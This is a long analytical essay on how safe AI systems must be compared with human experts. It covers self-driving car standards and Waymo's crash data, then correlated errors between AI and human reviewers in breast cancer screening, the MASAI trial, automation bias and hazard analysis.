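British law holds self-driving cars to the standard of a careful and competent driver, who also obeys the rules and anticipates hazards. The term "careful and competent" has no precise definition. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a demanding version of this standard, in which the driver is good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

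The most ambitious comparison is with the best drivers, such as the safest few per cent. Some members of the public suggested the advanced driving test to the department as a benchmark.

Some invented figures show how much the choice matters. Suppose impaired or distracted drivers account for 10% of human-driven miles and have 22 injury crashes per million miles, while other drivers have two and a self-driving car has 1.8. The human average is then four.

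| Human driver | Injury crashes per million miles | The car by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.0 | 55% fewer |
| Sober and attentive | 2.0 | 10% fewer |
| Careful and competent | 1.5 | 20% more |
| Best available | 0.6 | Three times as many |

Human crash rates also vary by place. Waymo estimates that average drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where its cars operate, but 1.95 on those in Phoenix. A self-driving car with three per million miles would have less than half the human rate in San Francisco and about one and a half times that in Phoenix. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warns that such averages can hide how much people's driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

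### Three principles for accepting a risk

A regulator who has chosen a human driver as the benchmark still has to decide how safe the car must be in comparison. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, mention two principles that safety engineers use. One, "globally at least equivalent", requires that a new system carry no more overall risk than whatever it replaces. Because only overall risk counts, a car may have more rear-end collisions than a human driver if fewer collisions of other kinds make up for them.

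A related principle is that self-driving cars should reduce net harm across the whole road system. They could satisfy one principle but not the other if they change how much people travel. Suppose a robotaxi has 80% fewer crashes per mile than the average driver. Each mile that replaces a human-driven mile reduces expected crashes by 0.8 of the average driver's per-mile rate, and each additional mile adds 0.2. Total crashes therefore rise only if the service drives more than four additional miles for each one it replaces. But if its passengers would otherwise have taken the train, nearly every mile is additional. Waymo says that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, but the threshold depends on which trips the robotaxis replace.

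The other principle Zhao and colleagues mention is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. In British practice, this means that whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a fleet cuts deaths from 100 to 50 a year, and an extra sensor would prevent ten more at a cost of £1 million per death prevented. If the country normally spends £2 million to prevent a road death, the operator should fit the sensor, even though the fleet already meets the other two principles. On its own, this principle could allow a car that is worse than a human driver if every improvement were too expensive, so regulators combine it with an upper limit on tolerable risk.

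### The law in late 2026

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer than they would be without these cars. Ministers must have particular regard to the principles when they decide whether a car may drive itself.

The Department for Transport published ten draft principles in June 2026. They include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with emergency services. The consultation ran until 9 September. The government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

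The draft sets no numerical target. The department argues that British trials will be too small to show whether a car has met one, that local crash records are unreliable in places, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help with the first approvals. It expects that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. Ordinary driving tests rely on the same reasoning, but it depends on assumptions about people that may not hold for software. The Act requires ministers to report every year on the cars' performance, which gives them a chance to check this reasoning.

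Members of the public at six government workshops moderately supported the standard. Their support grew once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a stricter standard.

The UN regulation uses almost the same standard. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum on vehicle standards approved it in June. Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, show that their test methods are credible, monitor their cars in service and record safety data in every vehicle. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the UN will treat the regulation as adopted.

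The regulation does not specify which human driver a self-driving car should be compared with. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a draft from the UN body responsible for the regulation, treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers must explain how they apply the concept, but the draft favours no single method. One company could therefore simulate an attentive driver's reactions while another checks a list of good driving behaviours, and the two could reach different conclusions about the same car. How strict the standard is in practice depends largely on whether the authorities that approve the cars can challenge a manufacturer's choice of a method that suits its own car.

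The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first US federal statute dedicated to the safety of self-driving cars, according to *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. It would override state bans as long as the manufacturer develops a safety case (Eno Center for Transportation, *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*). A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still considered it uncertain whether the full committee would agree on a bill. In May, a separate transport bill with federal rules for driverless commercial vehicles passed its committee by 62 votes to 2.

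The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is working on rules for how self-driving cars must drive. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants to define the required driving skills and test them objectively, so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether a car complies. NHTSA hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. Meanwhile, it has been removing rules written for human drivers, and in June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless cars.

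The American plan would give manufacturers clearer answers than the UN's approach, which relies more on safety cases and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. But a fixed test can cover only the situations its designers thought of, and developers can tune their software to pass it.

### What Waymo's record shows about injuries

The largest published record of driverless travel comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

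Waymo did the analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The crashes come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the data are free to download, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. Waymo compares these crashes with police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash that involves one of its moving cars, whoever was at fault.

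| Outcome | Crashes expected from average drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation, the usual method for counts of rare events, and assume that the human crash rate is known exactly. They account for chance variation but not for bias in the comparison with human drivers.

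The reduction varies widely between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where average drivers would have had 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so these figures don't show how often another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

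Analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Leaving freeways out of the human figures makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the result doesn't cover freeway driving. That is a serious gap, because Waymo suspended its freeway service in 2026 and recalled thousands of cars after some had driven through construction zones at speed. The cities in the record get hardly any snow. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The record therefore makes Waymo's cars look worse than they are if they do an unusually large share of their driving at night, and better if they do an unusually small share.

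Under-reporting affects the crash data for human drivers more than Waymo's. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. The estimate is national and may be wrong for particular cities, but even without the adjustment, Waymo's cars would have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

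The 95% reduction in serious injuries is impressive, but a single misclassified crash would change it far more than it would change the figure for all injuries. Waymo classifies serious crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%, which would still be large.

The human benchmark is the average driver, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared robotaxis with all human-driven cars and with those from model years 2018 to 2021. The robotaxis' injury claims were 92% lower than for all cars and 90% lower than for the newer ones, so the newer cars' safety features explain little of the difference. No similar comparison exists for sober and attentive drivers. Britain's draft principles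 call for human data that represent unimpaired, undistracted British drivers who follow the rules, and Waymo's benchmark does not.

Waymo's safety record is strong evidence that its cars have injured fewer people than average drivers would have on the same city streets. The record combines data from many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the newest version.

### What it can't yet show about deaths

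Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles, average drivers would kill about three people over the distance in the record. Waymo's cars had three crashes involving serious injury or death. Whether none or all of them were fatal, the number would be too small to show how Waymo's death rate compares with the national rate.

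It is plausible that deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries, since the cars don't speed, drink or look at a phone, but deaths may come from a different mix of crashes. Head-on collisions are especially dangerous, and Waymo's cars had nine that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected from human drivers, a difference that is not statistically significant. If self-driving cars prevented most minor crashes but few head-on ones, injuries would fall much more than deaths.

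Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what its software would have done. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This supports the idea that the cars would prevent many deaths. But the simulations include only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal a kind of fatal crash that only the software would cause.

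The software makes some mistakes that people rarely make. Besides the trouble in construction zones, Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and self-driving cars have obstructed emergency crews. These mistakes may not appear in injury records, because a car can pass a stopped school bus many times without hitting a child.

### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

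Surveys suggest that people want self-driving cars to be considerably safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate the risk. Waymo's cars meet that level for injuries, with a rate less than a fifth of the average driver's.

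After a new AI tool for knee X-rays misclassified a patient at a Copenhagen hospital, Lenskjold and colleagues asked medical staff what error rates they would accept from people and from AI (*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 2023). Employees of the radiology department would accept 11.3% from people but only 6.8% from AI. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that general mistrust may explain the gap, since people forgive a colleague they like more readily than a program.

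These answers show what people will tolerate, which helps predict a backlash, but they don't show that the difference is justified. The lower limit would make sense if the AI's average error did about 1.7 times as much harm as a person's, but then the hospital could limit the harm directly instead of using the error rate as a rough substitute.

One argument for a stricter standard is that the average driver is a poor benchmark. The average includes drunk drivers, so a bus company wouldn't hire someone just for being slightly safer than average, and the law expects every driver to be careful. This argument supports using a careful, competent driver as the standard, but not asking more of a machine than of that driver.

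A second argument is that a software fault affects the whole fleet. A person who misreads a construction zone makes one mistake, but an update could cause thousands of cars to make it on the same day. Gradual updates, close monitoring and the ability to stop the fleet quickly would help more than demanding a lower average crash rate, which addresses the problem only indirectly. A software repair also reaches every car.

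Another argument is that passengers consent to the risk of riding in a robotaxi, but nearby pedestrians do not. Pedestrians don't consent to the risk from human drivers either. Their lack of consent is a good reason to check that neither self-driving nor human-driven cars make passengers safer by making pedestrians less safe.

A better reason for requiring a margin is that estimates of crash rates are imprecise. If regulators approved every car whose estimated rate was just below the human rate, many of those cars would turn out to be more dangerous than human drivers. The required margin should be large when a car has driven few miles and shrink as the miles accumulate. Another reason is that companies that can easily afford to prevent more deaths shouldn't be allowed to stop improving their cars once they match human drivers.

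The main argument for accepting any net gain in safety is that people die while regulators wait for something better. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled several ways of introducing self-driving cars. The study found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers early would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

Whether introducing self-driving cars early saves more lives than waiting depends on how much it delays better cars. Suppose 1,000 people a year die on roads where self-driving cars could operate. Today's cars would prevent 200 of those deaths a year, and cars available in five years would prevent 800. Introducing today's cars would save 1,000 lives during those five years. But if public anger over early crashes delayed the better cars by two years, early introduction would save 1,400 lives over seven years, while waiting would save 1,600. Public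 opinion therefore matters even to someone who cares only about the number of deaths and considers the public's double standard irrational.

A stricter standard also has practical problems. Companies told the Department for Transport that nobody has defined a measurable level above "careful and competent", and the department expects that requiring one would delay self-driving cars and their benefits. A numerical margin would be easier to define, but proving that a car meets it would take longer.

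### A car that halves deaths but kills new people

Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and a self-driving fleet would kill 50. Forty of the 50 would have died with human drivers too, including the only two wheelchair users human drivers would have killed, both at night. The other ten are also wheelchair users crossing the road at night, whom the detector misses and no human driver would have hit. The fleet therefore saves 60 people a year and kills ten who would have lived.

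The fleet is safer than the average driver and causes a large net reduction in deaths. It would probably still fail a standard that judges whether it behaves like a careful and competent driver, because such a driver would have seen the ten people it missed. Under Britain's draft principles, ministers would also consider whether self-driving cars avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to a group of road users, which matters here because wheelchair users are now six times as likely to die.

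The company seems obliged to repair the detector, because the ten deaths share a cause and one repair might prevent them all. Someone who accepts any net gain would have no reason to object to this fleet or insist on the repair. The principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable would require the repair, even though total deaths have already halved. A rule against any new victims would take the cars off the road, saving the ten but leaving 60 other people to die each year. Regulators haven't applied such a rule to other safety equipment. When airbags in the 1990s killed some children who would otherwise have survived, American regulators kept the airbags, allowed less forceful ones and told parents to put children in the back seat.

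It is harder to decide what to do before the repair is ready. Suppose human drivers cause 30 deaths a year at night and the fleet causes 20, including the 12 wheelchair users. Suspending the fleet at night would save ten wheelchair users a year but lead to 20 more deaths among other people. Even a three-month suspension would save two or three wheelchair users and lead to about five other deaths. Suspension would therefore increase total deaths, though fairness to wheelchair users favours it. A lower speed limit for the fleet at night might avoid most of this conflict if it gave the cars time to stop for someone they recognised late.

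If the ten deaths instead had ten unrelated causes and the victims were all kinds of road users, no group would be worse off, and each repair would prevent only one death a year. The company could then more easily argue that some repairs weren't worth their cost.

A regulator could tell from the total only that deaths have halved. To find the ten, investigators have to reconstruct each fatal crash and ask whether a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. Comparing the fleet with the average driver is the right way to decide whether it saves lives, but deciding which crashes the company must learn to prevent requires a comparison with the careful driver. The data recorders that the UN regulation requires would help investigators make this second comparison if they record what the car's sensors detected as well as how the car moved.

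## AI and human judges checking each other

In many jobs, a person and an AI component can both look at the same case, so harm requires two mistakes instead of one. A driverless car lacks this protection because nobody is on board to notice a wheelchair user its detector misses. The second check helps less the more often the person and the AI make the same mistake.

Suppose a scientist overlooks 20% of the hazards in planned laboratory experiments and an AI assistant overlooks 30%. If their misses are independent, together they overlook only 6% of the hazards (0.2 × 0.3). The assistant catches 70% of the hazards the scientist misses, even though it is worse at spotting hazards overall.

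If the misses tend to coincide, the share that both overlook is

*pq* + *ρ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

where *p* and *q* are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives

0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.16 × 0.21) ≈ 0.15

The assistant now catches only about a quarter of the hazards the scientist misses. At a correlation of 0.76, it would catch none of them.

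Two judges can miss the same hazards even if they never communicate. Suppose a fifth of the hazards are hard to spot. The scientist misses 80% of those and 5% of the rest, while the assistant misses 90% of the hard ones and 15% of the rest. Overall, the scientist still misses 20% of hazards and the assistant 30%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, they both miss the same 15% of all hazards, and nearly all of these are hard to spot.

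In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) criticises a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers considered models unsafe to deploy if they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that a model which misses many hazards can still make a laboratory safer by catching some that people miss. This is correct, but Radpour's figures assume that the model's misses are independent of people's.

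| Scientist misses | AI misses | Both miss, if independent (Radpour) | Both miss, with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 18% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| 50% (tired, on a night shift) | 30% | 15% | 26% |

Radpour expects AI and human errors to be largely uncorrelated because software does not get tired or distracted, but offers no measurements. The argument is strongest when the scientist is tired, because tired people also overlook easy hazards, and the AI would catch most of those. A rested scientist mostly misses hard hazards, which the AI may miss too.

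### How often people and AI miss the same things

Breast screening provides some of the best measurements, because later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that readers missed. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) ran commercial software on 249,402 Danish mammograms (breast X-rays), which included 2,033 cancers. The software found about 64% of the cancers, as did the first radiologist to read each image. They disagreed on 23% of the cancers, so about 25% were missed by both.

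Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, studied 454 women who had been treated for cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. The AI software and the radiologists both found 205 of these cancers and both missed 145. The software alone found 66, and the radiologists alone found 38.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested people and AI models on 3,957 questions like those that arise in supervising AI systems, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is unsafe. Groups of three paid online raters answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly.

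| Judges | Miss rates | Both wrong | Both wrong, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and software (Kühl and colleagues) | 36%, 36% | 25% | 13% | 0.50 |
| Radiologist and software (Jung and colleagues) | 46%, 40% | 32% | 19% | 0.54 |
| Three raters and Sonnet (Shi and colleagues) | 38%, 35% | 22% | 13% | about 0.4 |

The three correlations for breast cancer can be calculated from the published counts. All are close enough to 0.5 that Radpour's 6% looks much too optimistic, although nobody has measured the correlation for laboratory hazards.

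A second AI model is usually a poorer check than a person. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

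This kind of agreement is especially dangerous because it gives no sign that anything is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the other models often outvoted it.

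Part of the overlap in breast screening comes from the images. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women whose cancers had appeared between screenings. In 69% of cases, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight. A second reader can do little about such tumours, but a different test might find them. In the study by Jung and colleagues, doctors used other means, such as ultrasound and MRI, to find the cancers that radiologists had missed on mammograms.

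Better software does not necessarily reduce the overlap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one product. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. The update improved the software mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

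### The MASAI trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could take over most of the second readings. Four sites screened 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the trial randomly assigned them to standard double reading or to reading with AI.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read the 7% that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start, but they saw the software's marks on suspicious spots only at the end of their own reading. Radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

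*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. These cover interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
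| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end of that interval is just below the 20% limit, so the result meets the limit, but it does not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

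Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 instead of 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early helps women whose tumours would have become dangerous later, but exposes others to unnecessary treatment. Reassuringly, the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that MASAI measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis.

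MASAI used one AI product in one country, but a German study of 463,094 women also found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

### Why it is easier to replace one reader than both

In MASAI, the software in effect replaced the second radiologist on about 93% of the mammograms. The Danish figures help explain why this can work. The first radiologist alone found 63.5% of the cancers, and the software alone found 64%. Together they flagged about 75%, while two radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements, found 74%. Software could therefore replace the second radiologist with little change in detection, as long as the third radiologist rejected few correct flags.

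The third radiologist is necessary because the formula for joint misses counts a cancer as found if either reader flags it, which assumes that every flag is acted on. The Danish radiologists and the software each wrongly flagged between 2% and 3% of healthy women, so recalling everyone flagged by either could nearly double the false alarms.

It also matters which radiologist the software replaces. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated several arrangements on the Danish images. Replacing the first reader did not detectably change the share of cancers found, while replacing the second, who usually had more experience, lowered it by 1.6 percentage points. In a third simulation, the software replaced both readers on mammograms with clearly low or high scores, and radiologists read the rest. This raised the share by 1.3 points, which is evidence against requiring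 a person to read every image.

But a simulation on old images assumes that the software will work the same way on new ones. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's software at 12 London sites without letting it influence care. At first it would have recalled 11% to 12% of women, while the first human readers recalled 4% to 5%. The researchers had set its threshold using images from 2016, and the 2023 images were different. When a radiologist also reads every scan, such a shift shows up as many disagreements between the radiologist and the software. If the software had replaced both readers, it could have caused thousands of needless recalls, or missed cancers if the shift had gone the other way, at every site using it.

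Radiologists in MASAI also overruled the software often. It rated 1.2% of the mammograms as extra-high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 39% of them. A programme that replaces one of two radiologists needs to show that the software adds about as much as the second radiologist did. A programme that replaces both must also show that the software works well enough without radiologists to overrule it.

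### When one judge sees the other's answer

The formula works with any correlation, but the correlation can rise when people see the AI's answer before they give their own. Automation bias can make a radiologist accept a wrong mark, or search less carefully where there is no mark.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The drop may be much smaller in ordinary practice, because the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of real products, and no patients were at risk.

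A smaller eye-tracking study tested how readers perform when the AI fails to mark a cancer. Ten British readers working alone found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% when they worked with the AI. If an AI system missed 30% of cancers, a drop of that size would raise the share of all cancers missed by both the AI and the reader from about 9% to 18%.

People respond to bad human advice in much the same way. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

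Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a larger test, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients' records and rated, from 0 to 10, their concern that each patient would need emergency care. Some saw an AI prediction, some saw AI notes on the relevant data, and some saw both or neither. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100% on a measure that rewarded high concern for emergencies and low concern for other patients. The notes had little influence, even when they contradicted the prediction. Showing people the evidence beside an AI's verdict may therefore not be enough to make them check the verdict.

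Average accuracy can hide this effect. In one test by Shi and colleagues, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. Their overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while it rose on questions Sonnet got right. A second method, which divided the work into smaller tasks, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong by almost as much as the first.

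Keeping the judgements separate does not solve the problem if nobody can tell which one is right. Accuracy would have been 78% if the correct answer had always been picked when either the raters or Sonnet had it. Shi and colleagues tested using confidence scores to choose between people and models in 260 combinations of tasks and methods. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better judge alone.

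Results from medicine are mixed. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found one from 40% to 55%. In another, 50 doctors working through written cases scored 76% with the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the results differ because a doctor can check a highlighted spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. The trials did not test this explanation.

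People may also give agreement too much weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses "correlation neglect", in which a person treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. Suppose one planned experiment in ten contains a hazard, and neither the scientist nor the assistant raises false alarms. If both clear an experiment, the chance that it contains a hazard is 0.7% if their misses are independent, but about 1.7% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, a scientist who assumes independence will underestimate the risk by more than half.

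Working with AI may also weaken people's skills. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found a growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in patients or season may explain part of the drop, and nobody knows whether it lasted. If the scientist's detection rate fell by the same proportion, from 80% to 63%, the share of hazards missed by both judges would rise from 6% to 11%, even if their errors were independent.

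Experience can also help people use AI. MASAI's interim analysis showed a 20% increase in cancer detection, and the full trial showed 29%. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to work with the software, which is a different skill from finding cancers without it.

### The competence shadow

Some human judges have to list everything that could go wrong, and such a list is harder to check than a single scan. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that AI assistance can make safety engineers worse at producing one. An engineer who starts from an AI-written list of hazards may never think of the ones it leaves out. For a robot that cares for elderly people, the AI might list collisions and mechanical faults but omit the ways a person with dementia could misunderstand the robot.

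Siddique identifies four causes and gives each an illustrative value:

1. The AI's categories shape what the engineer looks for, leaving 80% of possible hazards within reach.
2. Checking the AI's list takes up most of the engineer's effort, leaving 30% for finding new hazards.
3. Engineers doubt hazards that the AI did not mention, and keep only 70% of them.
4. Managers see how fast the AI works and cut the time available to 60%.

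Together, these factors reduce the engineer's ability to find what the AI missed to about 10% of its normal level. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. The engineer then finds only 0.1 × 0.85, or about 9%, of the 35% that the AI missed. The total is about 68%, well below the 85% the engineer would have found alone. By Siddique's formula, the AI would have to find about 84% of the hazards by itself for the two together to match the unaided engineer (Siddique gives 74%, which does not follow from the formula).

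If the engineer makes a list first and then asks the AI for additions, Siddique's model gives 90%. Separate lists by three analysts and the AI give 88%, but Siddique compares this with a single analyst. Three analysts without the AI would also reach 88%, so almost all of the improvement in this example comes from adding analysts rather than the AI.

Nobody has measured the four values in real safety work, so the 68% is only an illustration. It also depends on the engineer only reviewing the AI's list. An engineer who had already found 85% of the hazards would still know about them after reading that list. But the direction of the effect is plausible, because it fits the experiments in which people overlooked what the AI had missed. The easiest precaution is to have engineers write their own list before they see the AI's.

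### When human review adds protection

The share of hazards that both judges miss equals the AI's miss rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate on the hazards the AI misses. In the laboratory example with a correlation of 0.5, the scientist misses 20% of all hazards but about half of those the AI misses. A safety calculation that already includes the AI's failures should therefore use about 0.5 as the scientist's miss rate, not 0.2.

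An organisation can measure this figure by mixing known AI failures into ordinary work. A hospital could add 100 old scans in which the software missed a confirmed cancer, and count how many of those cancers its radiologists find while using the software. The Ohio State researchers likewise recommend testing people and AI together, with the AI performing well, moderately and badly.

Reviewers are more likely to catch the AI's mistakes if they commit to a judgement before they see its answer. MASAI partly did this by hiding the AI's marks, but not its risk score. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them evidence without a verdict. A reviewer with different information can add even more. For example, ultrasound can show tumours that a mammogram does not.

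Reviewers also need enough time to disagree and the authority to act on it, and settling the disagreements takes staff. In simulations by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, using AI as the second reader cut ordinary human readings by 46% but increased the readings needed to settle disagreements by 60%. Compared with two human readers, the combination found 231 additional cancers and missed 40 that the two readers had found. A hospital that skipped these extra readings to save money would lose some of those gains.

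If an AI system sends reviewers only its low-confidence cases, nobody sees its high-confidence mistakes. Reviewers should therefore also receive a random sample of high-confidence cases. They could also do some of their work without AI each month, which would keep them in practice and show whether their own detection rate was falling.

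## Jobs that comparison with a human expert describes well

A hospital can measure how well a radiologist and a model read scans because each scan is a separate case and later tests show who was right. Many jobs lack these features. Comparing an AI component with the human expert it would replace is most informative to engineers when the job meets six conditions: it has clear limits, somebody has measured how well people do it, its cases are largely separate, outcomes become known, other people have time to object, and a single error is survivable.

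When a job has clear limits, engineers can check that the component does all of it. Without those limits, a component may match the expert on every listed task and still omit something the expert did without being asked, such as noticing that a scan belongs to the wrong patient. Measurements of human performance give engineers a figure they can use to test whether a component is "as good as a doctor".

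If cases are separate, each error harms only one case, and the total harm is roughly the number of errors times the average harm. But if cases interact, one error can cause others, so two workers with the same error rate may do very different amounts of damage. Outcomes also have to become known, because without them a record measures only how often the reviewer and the component agree, and both can make the same mistake.

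A less obvious requirement is that people have time to object to what the component does. Human experts usually work among people who question them. A pharmacist, for example, may call a doctor about an odd dose. The harm experts do therefore depends on how well their colleagues catch mistakes as well as on their own skill. If colleagues catch nine out of ten of an expert's mistakes, a component that acts before anyone can react must make only a tenth as many mistakes as the expert to do no more harm.

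The last condition is necessary because even good experts fail fairly often. A component that matches an expert may be reliable enough where an error means a second appointment, but not nearly reliable enough where an error kills everyone on an aircraft.

### A trainee air traffic controller

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots when to turn, climb and descend. Existing tools warn controllers of conflicts but don't choose the instructions. Regulators want AI to do more, and the FAA has begun an $875 million effort to make American airspace more efficient (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

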